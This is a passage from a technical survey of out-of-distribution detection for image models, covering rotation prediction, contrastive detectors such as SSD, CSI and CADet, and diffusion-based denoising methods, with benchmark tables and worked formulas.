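| House numbers | 91.9% → 98.9% | 25.7% → 2.7% |
| Textures | 87.9% → 97.4% | 45.4% → 8.9% |
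| Places | 87.7% → 92.2% | 46.0% → 38.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 87.2% → 90.9% | 45.9% → 44.9% |
| Average of eight sets | 91.4% → 96.2% | 28.7% → 16.0% |

The largest gains in the table are on house numbers and textures, whose images look very different from CIFAR-10's. Textures may be easy to detect because they have no upright position, so their rotation is hard to predict. FPR95 hardly changed on CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble the training data but show other classes. The average also includes three sets of artificial noise and shapes.

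Golan and El-Yaniv had already tried a network with both outputs. They used the class labels only in training and scored test images by the transformation output alone. With CIFAR-10 as ID and small ImageNet pictures as OOD, the network reached 95.7%, against 92.1% for ODIN, a refinement of maximum softmax probability. But Ahmed and Courville (2019) point out in *Detecting semantic anomalies* that those ImageNet pictures include dogs, cats, frogs and birds, which are also CIFAR-10 classes. A detector could do well on this test by picking up differences in how the two data sets were collected.

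These comparisons change the training and the score at the same time, so they don't show whether rotation improves the classifier's features. Ahmed and Courville changed only the training and kept maximum softmax probability as the score. They held out one CIFAR-10 class at a time and measured average precision, which is roughly the share of flagged images that really are from the held-out class, averaged over thresholds. Random guessing would score about 10%. Adding the auxiliary rotation loss raised the average across classes from 34.9% to 40.2%. The gain was 15 points when cats were held out, but only about one point for deer and ships.

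The gain nearly disappeared with closely related classes from ImageNet. Average precision rose from 23.9% to 24.7% for held-out breeds of hound and from 21.5% to 21.7% for held-out types of car. Such small gains are expected if rotation prediction teaches rough shape, because a network can detect that a beagle is upside down without identifying its breed.

### What the auxiliary term adds, and when it conflicts

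Whether an auxiliary loss helps the classifier at a given moment depends on the directions in which the two losses push the shared weights. Let g be the gradient of the classifier's loss, a the gradient of the auxiliary loss, and η the size of the training step. For a small step, the classifier's loss changes by approximately

$$-\eta\bigl(\lVert g \rVert^2 + \lambda \langle g, a \rangle\bigr)$$

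The second term is the auxiliary contribution. *TME-ContextNet* (2026), a method for classifying cell nuclei, uses it to explain its own auxiliary loss. The inner product ⟨g, a⟩ is positive when the gradients point in similar directions, so the classifier improves faster, and negative when they conflict, so the classifier improves more slowly or gets worse.

*Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity* (2018) gives an example with a single weight θ, where the main loss is (θ − 10)² and the auxiliary loss is θ². At θ = −20, both losses fall as θ rises, so the auxiliary loss helps. At θ = 5, the main loss pushes θ up towards 10 and the auxiliary loss pushes it down towards 0. If the auxiliary loss is weighted by λ, the combined loss is lowest at θ = 10/(1 + λ). Training then stops at 5 with λ = 1 and at about 9.1 with λ = 0.1.

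The same paper suggests ignoring the auxiliary loss whenever the gradients conflict. But *ForkMerge* (2023) found that gradient conflict was not strongly correlated with harm to the main task, and that the harm could even be worse when the gradients agreed. This is probably because gradients describe progress on the training data, while the goal is to perform well on new data. An auxiliary loss that slows the classifier's training may also keep it from overfitting.

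The best λ depends on how much the classifier can learn from its own labels. For linear regression with one auxiliary task, *Expectation Error Bounds for Transfer Learning in Linear Regression* (2026) shows that λ affects the expected error through

$$\frac{c + \lambda^2 f}{(1 + \lambda)^2}$$

Here c is the error from learning the main task alone, which grows with label noise and shrinks with more examples, and f is the error from relying on the auxiliary task alone. The best weight is λ = c/f. If c = 1 and f = 4, then λ = 0.25 reduces the error from 1 to 0.8, but λ = 1 raises it to 1.25. The formula doesn't carry over directly to deep networks, but it suggests that an auxiliary loss is most useful when labels are scarce or unreliable. In line with this, Hendrycks and colleagues replaced some of CIFAR-10's training labels with random ones and found that rotation prediction cut the average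 error from 27.4% to 21.8%.

Ahmed and Courville set λ to 0.5 for CIFAR-10, choosing it by classification accuracy on validation data to avoid using OOD examples. However, higher accuracy does not always mean better detection. When they hid a random square near the centre of each training image, accuracy rose from 96.0% to 96.3%, while average precision on held-out classes fell from 34.9% to 34.4%.

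### Images without an upright position

Rotation prediction assumes that the data has a usual orientation. According to the survey *Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2021), satellite and drone images may not have one. A cell under a microscope can also lie at any angle, and many textures look the same whichever way they are turned.

On such data, Bergman and colleagues compared Hendrycks and colleagues' label-free detector with nearest-neighbour distance in the features of a network pretrained on ImageNet with labels. The figures are average AUROCs with one class treated as normal.

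| Data | Rotation and shifts | Pretrained features |
|---|---|---|
| Aerial images | 83.2% | 92.2% |
| White blood cells | 60.5% | 82.9% |
| Cats and dogs | 88.5% | 97.5% |
| Flowers | 65.9% | 93.9% |
| Birds | 64.4% | 95.2% |

Bergman and colleagues attribute the results on aerial images and blood cells partly to these images having no upright position, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The gap on aerial images is nine points, the same as for cats and dogs, which do have an upright position. The detector could also still use the shifts, because the objects in the aerial images were centred. The result on blood cells is much worse, but there were only a few tens of training images per class, and the results on flowers and birds, which also had few, were about as bad.

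*Extending and Analyzing Self-Supervised Learning Across Domains* (Wallace and Hariharan, 2020) trained networks without labels on 16 kinds of images, then measured how well a simple classifier could recognise the classes from the features. This shows how much class information a feature-based OOD score could use, though it is not a test of OOD detection itself. Rotation features reached 15% accuracy on textures, less than half that of a network trained with labels. On satellite images they reached 70%, better than the other self-supervised tasks, so rotation prediction can still learn useful features when images have no obvious upright position.

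On images of colon tissue, the network predicted rotation with 95% accuracy, although tissue on a slide has no natural top. Yet its features gave less than 60% accuracy in classifying the type of tissue, compared with 79% for features from a network with random weights. Wallace and Hariharan concluded that the network was using a hidden cue in the images that was unrelated to the tissue.

This limits what one can learn from checking whether the task is solvable. *Transformation Based Deep Anomaly Detection in Astronomical Images* (2020) trains a classifier to distinguish each pair of transformations and drops one of the pair if accuracy is close to 50%. The check needs no labels and would catch the problem with the mirrored 8s, but rotation would easily pass it on the colon slides.

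Wallace and Hariharan suggest a better test, although it needs class labels. They trained rotation predictors on half the classes and tested them on all the classes. The worse a predictor did on unseen classes, the more useful rotation features tended to be for recognising classes. If a predictor does equally well on unseen classes, it has probably learned a solution that doesn't depend on the class, and then the rotation loss can't flag new classes either. For example, birds have a clear upright position, but the images closest to each other in feature space showed birds in the same pose with completely different colours.

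### When orientation is the anomaly

Sometimes an inspector needs to check an object's orientation. *SubspaceAD* (2026), a detector of manufacturing defects, adds rotated copies of normal parts to its reference images so that a part's angle doesn't matter. It leaves these copies out for transistors, because they would make a transistor mounted sideways look normal.

To predict rotation, a network needs features that keep the orientation, which training it to treat rotated copies as the same would discard. Suppose a network has learned to predict rotation on correctly mounted transistors, and a test image shows one mounted a quarter turn out of place. The network will probably be wrong by 90 degrees on all four rotated copies. If it gives each correct angle a probability of 0.01, the OOD score is 4.6, far above the 1.39 for guessing. The drawback is that a photograph of a dog taken with the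 camera on its side gets a high score for the same reason, even though "dog" is a familiar class.

Predicting rotation can conflict with classification if the classifier is also trained on rotated images. Ahmed and Courville trained their classification layer only on upright images and used the rotated copies only for the rotation layer. They argue that if the classifier also had to ignore rotation, the network would need one set of features that discards orientation and another that keeps it. The two tasks would then share fewer features, and the auxiliary loss would help the classifier less.

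## Contrastive learning: SSD and CSI

Contrastive learning trains a network to give two altered copies of the same image similar features and to give other images different ones. One copy might be cropped to a corner and the other faded. Unlike a rotation predictor, the network needs features that ignore whatever changed between the copies, so the choice of changes strongly affects what the features contain.

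### SimCLR and its loss

Most contrastive OOD detectors build on SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*. Training repeats four steps:

1. Take a batch of N images and make two random "views" of each by cropping, resizing, mirroring, shifting the colours and blurring.
2. Pass every view x through an encoder f, a large network that outputs the features z = f(x). In the standard version these are 2,048 numbers.
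3. Pass the features through a small extra network g, called the projection head, which outputs a shorter vector u = g(z) of 128 numbers.
4. Compute the loss from the vectors u, and adjust both networks to reduce it.

For a view i whose partner is view j, the loss is

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(u_i, u_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(u_i, u_k)/\tau)}$$

Here sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The temperature τ controls how strongly differences in similarity count. The sum covers the partner and the negatives, which are the views of all other images in the batch.

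In a batch of two images, each view has one partner and two negatives. Suppose the similarity is 0.9 with the partner and 0.1 with each negative, and τ is 0.5. The partner contributes exp(0.9/0.5) ≈ 6.05 and each negative exp(0.1/0.5) ≈ 1.22, so the loss is −log(6.05/8.49) ≈ 0.34. If all three similarities were equal, the loss would be log 3 ≈ 1.10. Chen and colleagues usually use much larger batches, of 4,096 images, which give each view 8,190 negatives.

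The temperature τ affects detection. With τ = 0.1, the same similarities give a loss of only 0.0007, so training can barely reduce it further. When Sehwag and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-100, the AUROC fell from 89.5% at a temperature of 0.5 to 85.5% at 0.1 and 66.7% at 0.001.

The loss does not use class labels, so photographs of two different dogs are negatives for each other, just like photographs of a dog and a lorry. The hope is that the two dogs still end up closer together than the dog and the lorry, because features that stay the same under cropping and colour changes tend to describe the object.

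### What the augmentations discard

Two crops of one photograph usually have similar colours. Chen and colleagues found that a histogram of pixel intensities is enough to tell images apart, so a network trained only on crops could match views by colour without learning any shapes. Shifting the colours at random removes this shortcut and also helps OOD detection, at least on everyday objects. In *CSI*, Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020) trained SimCLR on one CIFAR-10 class at a time, with the other nine as OOD. The average AUROC was 87.9%, dropping to 78.8% without the colour shifts and to 55.7% without the cropping.

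But the same colour shifts remove colour as a clue. Suppose a detector is trained on red flowers and then tested on a yellow flower of the same shape. During training, the shifts turned some views of the red flowers yellow or orange, and the loss penalised the network for giving these views different features from other views of the same flower. The yellow flower therefore gets nearly the same features as a red one, and nearly the same value on any score computed from them, including Mahalanobis distance and nearest-neighbour distance. *Rethinking the Augmentation Module in Contrastive Learning* (2022) gives the example of morning glories, whose colour helps to identify them.

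Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, measured this kind of information loss for rotation. They trained a contrastive network on 100 ImageNet classes, and a simple classifier fitted to its features predicted how far an image was turned with 61.1% accuracy. When the contrastive training included rotated views, accuracy fell to 43.3%, compared with 25% for guessing. Their remedy gives the network several outputs, each of which must ignore every augmentation except one, so the shared features have to keep all the information. With colour and rotation handled this way, accuracy rose from 36.7% to 39.6% on 200 bird species and from 36.2% to 44.0% on about a thousand species of plants and animals.

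The network loses only part of the information, mostly in the projection head. Chen and colleagues trained a SimCLR network with rotated views and could then predict the rotation with 67.6% accuracy from the encoder's features z, but only 25.6% from the projected vector u. This is why most users discard the head after training. Colour information can also survive. Features from a large SimCLR network trained on ImageNet without labels gave 95.0% accuracy on flower species, slightly above the 94.2% from a network trained with labels, though they did worse on birds (48.4% against 56.4%).

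*Feature Dropout* (2022) argues that augmentations must do more than teach the model to ignore the changes they make. If researchers wanted features without colour, they could convert every image to grey, but they don't, because many tasks need colour. It is therefore safer to claim only that an augmentation makes a feature less reliable for detection, since it may not always remove the feature.

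### SSD

SSD is SimCLR followed by a distance score. Sehwag and colleagues train the encoder on unlabelled ID images, discard the projection head and scale each feature vector to length one. They then score a test image by its squared Mahalanobis distance from the training features. They set the threshold using held-out ID images.

A single cluster worked best with features from the network's last block of layers, so the main results use one. A deeper network made little difference. Longer training and larger batches helped most with CIFAR-100, the hardest of the OOD sets for a model trained on CIFAR-10. On STL-10, another collection of photographs, adding 10,000 unlabelled images to the 5,000 training images also raised the AUROC against CIFAR-100, from 94.7% to 99.4%.

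With CIFAR-10 as ID, SSD's AUROC was 99.6% for house numbers and 90.6% for CIFAR-100, compared with 2.5% and 51.3% for an autoencoder. Rotation prediction was almost as good as SSD on house numbers (97.9%) but clearly worse on CIFAR-100 (81.2%), so the contrastive features improved on rotation prediction most when the OOD photographs resembled the ID ones but showed new classes.

On ImageNet-O, a collection designed to be difficult for detectors trained on ImageNet, SSD's AUROC was 45.2%, worse than guessing, while Mahalanobis distance on a supervised network's features reached 75.5%. SSD's poor result came mainly from its score, which uses only distance from the ID data. Sehwag and colleagues also tried a score that subtracts the distance to some OOD examples from the distance to the ID data. With one example from each ImageNet-O class, this score raised the AUROC of the contrastive features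 to 89.4%, which shows that the features did distinguish the two sets.

### CSI

SimCLR leaves out rotated views because they make its features worse for classification. Tack and colleagues found that training the network to match rotated views to the original also makes detection worse, lowering the average AUROC on single CIFAR-10 classes from 87.9% to 76.5%. So their method, CSI ("contrasting shifted instances"), uses rotated views as negatives instead. It trains the network to separate an upright dog from the same dog upside down, as if the second were an OOD input.

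Each image first becomes four copies, turned by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. SimCLR's usual augmentations then make two views of each copy. With 128 images there are 1,024 views. Each has one partner, from the same image at the same angle, and 1,022 negatives, of which six show the same image at other angles. A second loss trains the network to predict the rotation, as in the previous section. The total is

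$$L_{\text{CSI}} = L_{\text{contrast}} + \lambda L_{\text{shift}}$$

with λ = 1 in all the experiments.

The basic score uses the projected vector u. For training images x₁, x₂ and so on, it is

$$s(x) = \max_m\ \mathrm{sim}(u(x_m), u(x)) \cdot \lVert u(x) \rVert$$

A high value indicates a familiar image, so the OOD score is the negative of this value. An image with a similarity of 0.9 to its nearest training image and a vector of length 20 has a value of 18, while one with a similarity of 0.8 and a length of 12 has a value of 9.6. The length helps because familiar images tend to get longer vectors. It isn't obvious why this happens, since the loss depends only on the angles between vectors, but Tack and colleagues offer an intuitive explanation.

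The full score sums this quantity over the four rotations, each time comparing the test image with training images rotated by the same angle. It then adds the rotation predictor's output for the correct angle and averages the total over many random views.

Both of CSI's losses improve detection. The contrastive loss with shifted negatives raised the average AUROC on single CIFAR-10 classes from 87.9% to 91.6%. Rotation prediction alone reached 88.6%, and the two losses together reached 94.3%. On unlabelled CIFAR-10, a simple classifier reached about 90% accuracy with either SimCLR's or CSI's features, so CSI's advantage doesn't seem to come from features that describe the known classes better.

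Similar classes remained difficult to tell apart, and the results depended on which class was treated as normal. A detector trained on cats had an AUROC of only 67.0% for detecting dogs, but one trained on dogs had 90.3% for detecting cats. Training on cars gave 95.0% for trucks, and training on trucks gave 72.3% for cars.

### Choosing the shift

Tack and colleagues choose the shifting transformation without using OOD examples. They train plain SimCLR on the ID data and measure how well its score separates original images from transformed ones. They call this AUROC the transformation's "OOD-ness" and prefer transformations with a high value, as long as the images remain meaningful. The table gives the results for single CIFAR-10 classes. Without any of these transformations, the AUROC for detecting other classes was 87.9%.

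| Transformation | OOD-ness | AUROC as a matching view | AUROC as a negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 85.2% | 76.5% | 94.3% |
| Shuffled tiles | 83.8% | 73.1% | 90.7% |
| Hidden square | 79.5% | 84.3% | 88.5% |
| Blur | 76.0% | 88.0% | 89.2% |
| Noise | 74.4% | 85.5% | 89.3% |
| Edge filter | 69.2% | 85.0% | 88.3% |

The rule picked out the two best negatives, rotation and shuffled tiles. It was less useful for ranking the others, where the differences were small.

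Rotation is a poor choice for textures. Tack and colleagues trained on a set of texture photographs and used images of textiles as OOD. A rotated texture looks like any other texture, so CSI with rotation pushes apart images that are equally normal. It did worse than plain SimCLR, while CSI with added noise did better. The OOD-ness test predicted these results, because SimCLR could not separate rotated textures from the originals but could separate noisy ones. But OOD-ness measures only how unusual a transformation looks, not whether real anomalies will look like that, and the *CSI* poster lists which transformations to contrast as an open question.

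### Did the labels matter?

The best argument for these methods is that they matched ordinary classifiers trained with labels, which suggests that class labels are not essential for detecting new classes. SSD and a supervised network both had an AUROC of 90.6% for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 when trained for equally long and scored by Mahalanobis distance. SSD did better than the supervised network in 56% of the pairs of data sets that Sehwag and colleagues tried. In Tack and colleagues' tests, CSI without labels reached 89.2% on CIFAR-100, compared with 85.8% for the maximum softmax probability of a classifier. When both were trained on 30 ImageNet classes, CSI beat the classifier on five of eight OOD sets, including food (89.2% against 79.8%) and flowers (94.7% against 89.7%).

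However, the comparison depends on the score and on which dataset is treated as in-distribution. The table shows AUROCs for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in both directions, including those of a newer detector from *Universal Novelty Detection Through Adaptive Contrastive Learning* (2024). That paper is also the source of the 56.2% for CSI.

| Detector | Labels | CIFAR-10 as ID | CIFAR-100 as ID |
|---|---|---|---|
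| Rotation prediction | No | 81.2% | 50.1% |
| CSI | No | 89.2% | 56.2% |
| SSD | No | 90.6% | 69.6% |
| Adaptive contrastive learning | No | 92.4% | 72.5% |
| Classifier, Mahalanobis distance | Yes | 90.6% | 55.3% |
| Classifier, maximum softmax probability | Yes | 89.8% | 78.0% |
| SSD+ | Yes | 93.4% | 78.3% |

With CIFAR-100 as ID, SSD beats the supervised network only when both use Mahalanobis distance. The simplest supervised score, maximum softmax probability, beats every detector trained without labels in that column. CIFAR-100 has a hundred varied classes, so a cat or truck from CIFAR-10 probably resembles something in the training data, which makes knowing the boundaries between classes more useful.

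The classifier that CSI beat was also weaker than the one Sehwag and colleagues tested, which used a larger network and reached 89.8%, slightly more than CSI. Labels still helped when used in the contrastive training. SSD+, which pulls together images of the same class, improved on SSD in both directions.

Some standard tests were also too easy. Tack and colleagues found that two widely used OOD sets, made from shrunken images from ImageNet and the scene dataset LSUN, contained artefacts from faulty resizing, which a detector could pick up without recognising anything in the image. When they resized LSUN correctly, CSI's AUROC fell from 97.5% to 90.3%, and a rotation-based detector's fell from 89.2% to 77.7%.

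### Are shifted negatives necessary?

CSI works only if the shifted images are unlike normal ones and can stand in for real anomalies. In *No Shifted Augmentations (NSA)*, Yousef, Ackermann and colleagues (2023) object that users often can't know in advance whether this holds. They argue that shifted negatives treat only a symptom of the underlying problem, which is how contrastive learning spreads out the features.

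They trained SimCLR on single CIFAR-10 classes for thousands of passes through the data, far longer than usual. Detection peaked after a few hundred passes and then got much worse. A simple classifier could still recognise object classes from the features almost as accurately as before, so the features had kept their content, but their arrangement had changed. Because the loss pushes every image away from every other, the features of the normal class gradually spread over the whole sphere of possible directions. An OOD image then has a good chance of landing near a normal one.

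To measure the spread, Yousef and colleagues fitted a von Mises–Fisher distribution, a bell curve on a sphere:

$$p(z) = C(\kappa)\, e^{\kappa \mu^{\top} z}$$

Here μ is the average direction, κ is the concentration and C(κ) makes the probabilities add up to one. A large κ means the features cluster around μ, and κ = 0 means they are spread evenly. During SimCLR training, κ fell steadily.

Their fix is to scale the encoder's features to length one before they enter the projection head. The network can then reduce the loss only by changing the direction of its features, and in practice the features stay more concentrated. They also tried SimSiam, a related method that pulls two views together but uses no negatives, so it doesn't push normal images apart. The table gives average AUROCs for single CIFAR-10 classes. In the last column, OOD images made up 10% of the training data, as might happen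 with unchecked data.

| Training | Clean data | 10% OOD images |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 86.3% | 65.6% |
| SimCLR, scaled features | 88.9% | 79.8% |
| SimCLR, shifted negatives | 90.7% | 79.6% |
| SimCLR, both | 92.9% | 83.9% |
| SimSiam | 89.5% | 83.2% |
| SimSiam, scaled features | 91.7% | 86.3% |

These figures only partly support the paper's title. A detector can do well without shifted negatives, but adding them to SimCLR with scaled features still gained four points on both clean and contaminated data. SimSiam did better on contaminated CIFAR-10, but SimCLR with both changes did better on contaminated Fashion-MNIST (80.9% against 75.3%).

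CSI remained the best on clean CIFAR-10, at 94.3%. Yousef and colleagues' best version without shifted negatives, which combines scores from several layers, reached 92.5%. With contaminated data, their method did better, at 88.5% compared with 84.5% for CSI. CSI is also much slower, because it needs 160 passes through the network per test image, while their method needs one.

So shifted negatives help when the ID images have a clear orientation, but may hurt detection when they don't. However, Yousef and colleagues tested only with a single normal class, and they accept that spreading the features out helps when the training data contains many classes. Their results therefore don't show whether CSI needs its shifts for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100.

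### CADet

CSI compares a test image with training images. Guille-Escuret, Rodriguez and colleagues (2022), in *CADet*, also compare it with itself. A contrastive network learns to match views of its training images, so it should be a little worse at matching views of an unfamiliar one. CADet makes 50 random views of the test image and computes two averages: the similarity m_in among those views, and their similarity m_out to views of 300 held-out ID images. The score is

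$$s(x) = m_{\text{in}}(x) + \gamma\, m_{\text{out}}(x)$$

Again, a high value means a familiar image. CADet sets the factor γ to give the two parts equal variance on another 2,000 ID images, so it needs no OOD data for tuning. On ImageNet, the variances were 0.000083 and 0.0017, which makes γ about 0.22.

New classes mainly lowered m_out. The similarity among an image's own views was more useful for detecting adversarial images, which contain tiny changes designed to make a classifier fail. CADet's AUROC for these averaged 96.1%, against 92.9% for the best other method, although that method used adversarial examples for tuning.

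For new classes, the results were mixed. The first row of the table trained without labels, and the others trained with them.

| Detector | Plants from iNaturalist | ImageNet-O |
|---|---|---|
| CADet, contrastive features | 83.4% | 82.3% |
| CADet, supervised features | 95.3% | 70.7% |
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.6% | 56.1% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 89.5% | 80.2% |

CADet's 82.3% on ImageNet-O is far above SSD's 45.2%, although both use contrastive features from the same type of network. The training settings also differed, but the gap fits the earlier evidence that SSD's poor results came largely from its scoring method. On plant photographs, contrastive features did worse than supervised ones, and Guille-Escuret and colleagues suspect that the backgrounds are the cause. Two crops of a photograph often share a background, so contrastive training encourages the network to represent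 it, and the plant photographs have backgrounds similar to those in ImageNet.

The same paper has evidence that contrastive features also respond to how a data set was collected. CIFAR-10.1 is a newer set of photographs with the same classes as CIFAR-10. Guille-Escuret and colleagues took 500 images from each set and tested whether the two samples came from the same distribution. With contrastive features, the test detected a difference in 99.7% of trials, compared with 88.4% for supervised features. This sensitivity is useful for detecting a change of domain or camera, but it could cause false alarms for someone who wants to detect only new classes. The test also needs many images at once. With 50 from each set, it detected the difference in only 15% of trials.

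### Newer detectors

Later work keeps the contrastive loss but changes which inputs it pulls together. *Contrastive Representation Modeling for Anomaly Detection* (2025) combines ideas from both sides of the dispute over shifted negatives. Its training keeps normal inputs close together, which addresses the spreading that Yousef and colleagues described, and pushes outliers away from the normal inputs. It also keeps the outliers different from one another, so the network doesn't have to treat all anomalies as one class. A version that works on small image patches can locate defects in manufactured parts.

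*Towards More Trustworthy Deep Code Models by Enabling Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) applies contrastive learning to code paired with natural-language text. Using these pairs instead of two altered copies of one input avoids having to decide which changes to a program preserve its meaning, but it works only where matching text exists.

*Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Salhab, Ameyed and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest figures. Its method links each SimCLR feature vector to its nearest neighbours, divides the resulting graph into clusters and uses the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest cluster. The reported AUROC is 99.9% for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 and also for the reverse. SSD reached 69.6% on the reverse with the same kind of features and the same distance.

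The clustering doesn't seem to explain a jump of 30 points. Replacing the graph method with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, left the result at 99.9%, and Sehwag and colleagues had found that more clusters made SSD worse on features from the last block of layers. A difference in how the ID and OOD images were prepared could produce near-perfect separation, as the badly resized test sets did for other detectors. Until someone rules out such a difference, 99.9% is weak evidence that unlabelled detectors have solved this test.

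## Diffusion models and denoising error

A diffusion model is a network that learns to remove random noise from images. People mostly use these models to generate pictures, starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. For OOD detection, a diffusion model works more like an autoencoder. The detector adds noise to a test image, removes it with the network and measures how far the result is from the original. This again assumes that only familiar images come back almost unchanged.

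### Noise as an adjustable bottleneck

Training needs no labels. Each step takes a training image x, picks a noise level t between 1 and 1,000, and mixes the image with noise:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

Here ε is a random number for every pixel, drawn from a standard bell curve, and ᾱ falls from almost 1 at the lowest noise level to almost 0 at the highest. The network receives the noisy image and the level t, and outputs an estimate ε̂ of the noise. The loss is the squared error of that estimate:

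$$L = \lVert \epsilon - \hat\epsilon(x_t, t) \rVert^2$$

An estimate of the noise is also an estimate of the clean image, because subtracting the noise and rescaling gives

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

Suppose ᾱ is 0.25, a pixel has the value 0.8 and its noise is −0.5. The noisy value is 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.87 × 0.5, or about −0.03. If the network estimates the noise as −0.4, the reconstructed pixel is about 0.63.

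Adding noise destroys information in the input, as an autoencoder's narrow code does, and the network can fill the gap only with regularities learned from its training images. A little noise hides fine texture, while a lot leaves only the rough layout. At the highest noise level, nothing of the input remains, so the output is a new image unrelated to it. The width of an autoencoder's code is fixed before training, but a user can change the amount of noise at test time, so one trained network can act as a bottleneck of any width.

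A diffusion model can remove noise in one step or in many small ones. In one step, it outputs roughly the average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one, which is blurry when there is a lot of noise. With many small steps, it produces one sharp image from among those possibilities.

### Reconstructing from many noise levels

Since nobody knows in advance which noise level will expose an unfamiliar image, Graham, Nachev and colleagues (2022), in *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection*, use a hundred of them. Their detector works as follows:

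1. Add noise to the test image at 100 levels, evenly spaced from almost none to the maximum.
2. Remove the noise from each copy in small steps, which gives 100 reconstructions.
3. Compare each reconstruction with the original in two ways, by squared error and by LPIPS. LPIPS is the distance between the features that an image classifier computes for the two pictures, and it agrees better with human judgements of similarity.
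4. Convert each of the 200 measurements into a number of standard deviations above or below its average on held-out ID images, and take the mean.

A diffusion model trained on house numbers produced recognisable reconstructions of house-number images up to a noise level of 500 or 600. Its reconstructions of other images began to differ visibly from the originals above level 100 and bore almost no resemblance to them by level 400. Above level 700, the outputs had little to do with the input for either kind of image.

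Graham and colleagues compared the detector with autoencoders and with likelihood methods based on Glow. The strongest likelihood method, density-of-states estimation, checks whether several quantities computed by the flow are typical of ID data. The table gives the AUROC for seven of their 15 pairs of data sets. The Mahalanobis column shows the combined score of Denouden and colleagues.

| ID → OOD | Likelihood | Density of states | Autoencoder | Autoencoder, Mahalanobis | Diffusion |
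|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST → MNIST | 8.5% | 98.1% | 75.0% | 94.9% | 97.4% |
| CIFAR-10 → house numbers | 6.1% | 96.4% | 3.2% | 4.5% | 97.9% |
| CIFAR-10 → faces | 52.3% | 54.6% | 75.3% | 71.8% | 68.5% |
| Faces → CIFAR-10 | 67.4% | 84.9% | 42.1% | 64.2% | 99.0% |
| House numbers → CIFAR-10 | 99.0% | 98.9% | 99.4% | 99.3% | 99.0% |
| Faces → faces upside down | 57.9% | 69.6% | 53.2% | 71.6% | 93.3% |
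| House numbers → upside down | 50.2% | 50.3% | 49.9% | 50.6% | 58.2% |

The diffusion detector beat density-of-states estimation on 13 of the 15 pairs. The autoencoders did well when the OOD images had more complicated textures than the ID images and failed when the OOD images were plainer. Changing their bottleneck improved detection in some cases but worsened it in others. Adding a layer to the memory autoencoder of Gong and colleagues and enlarging its memory raised the AUROC from 56.9% to 91.5% on MNIST but lowered it from 98.6% to 89.3% on house numbers against CIFAR-10. A single noise level was not enough for the diffusion detector. At level 250, with squared error alone, its AUROC for CIFAR-10 against house numbers was 37.8%.

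On small medical images, with one of six kinds of scan as ID and the other five as OOD, the lowest AUROC was 99.3%. The scans included hand X-rays, breast MRI and head CT, so the OOD images differed from the ID images in body part and often in type of scanner.

None of these tests uses new classes of the same kind of image. *EigenScore* (Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a rival score, reports an AUROC of 61.8% for the same method on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, and 46.2% with the datasets swapped. The contrastive detector SSD reached 90.6% and 69.6% on these pairs.

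The method is also slow. One hundred reconstructions take 5,050 passes through the network, even with a fast sampling procedure. Using only 25 reconstructions lowered AUROC by just 0.6 points on average, but Graham and colleagues recommend the method for uses such as medical imaging, where a warning can acceptably take minutes, and not for self-driving cars.

### Masking and inpainting

A detector can also hide part of an image instead of adding noise to all of it. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Diffusion Inpainting*, divide the image into an 8 × 8 grid and remove half the squares in a checkerboard pattern. An ordinary diffusion model then fills in the gaps without retraining. It starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. After each step, the visible squares are overwritten with the original image at the current noise level, to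 help the generated squares match them. The detector does this ten times, swapping the hidden and visible squares each time, and the OOD score is the median LPIPS distance between the results and the original.

The AUROC averaged 90.7% over 12 pairs of data sets, compared with 83.3% for the complexity-corrected likelihood. It was 99.2% for CIFAR-10 against house numbers, but only 60.7% for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 and 56.8% for the reverse.

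The size of the hidden area still matters. When the ID images were MNIST digits and the OOD images were handwritten Japanese characters, hiding a square in the middle pushed the AUROC below 50%, because too little of the digit remained to determine the rest. With faces as ID, the same square worked slightly better than the checkerboard, because faces are regular enough for the model to fill in the centre plausibly, while on other pictures it added face-like patches. Replacing the mask with noise at level 500 made little difference on two of the three pairs (from 60.7% to 60.0% on CIFAR-100 and from 99.2% to 97.6% on house numbers), so how much information remains seems to matter more than whether the rest is hidden or noised.

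The distance measure mattered far more. With CIFAR-10 as ID and house numbers as OOD, switching from squared error to LPIPS raised the AUROC from 15.5% to 99.2% in Liu and colleagues' tests and from 40.2% to 98.5% in Graham and colleagues' tests. But LPIPS did worse than squared error when Graham and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 against faces, with an AUROC of 50.5% compared to 70.3%.

The diffusion model needs no labels, but detectors that use LPIPS depend on them indirectly, because the classifier behind LPIPS learned its features from labelled photographs. Liu and colleagues improved detection of new classes by comparing images using the features of a large contrastive network trained on other data, which raised the AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 60.7% to 71.3%. Mahalanobis distance on pretrained features reached 80.6% without a diffusion model.

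### Why unfamiliar inputs can have lower error

Squared error fails on house numbers because they are easier to denoise than CIFAR-10's photographs, even for a network that has never seen one. Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, make this precise for an ideal denoiser, which outputs the average clean image given the noisy one. Let $D_{\text{ID}}$ be the ideal denoiser for ID data and $D_{\text{OOD}}$ the one for OOD data, and let $V_{\text{ID}}$ and $V_{\text{OOD}}$ be the average error of each on its own data. When a detector uses $D_{\text{ID}}$ on everything, the average error on OOD inputs minus the average error on ID inputs is

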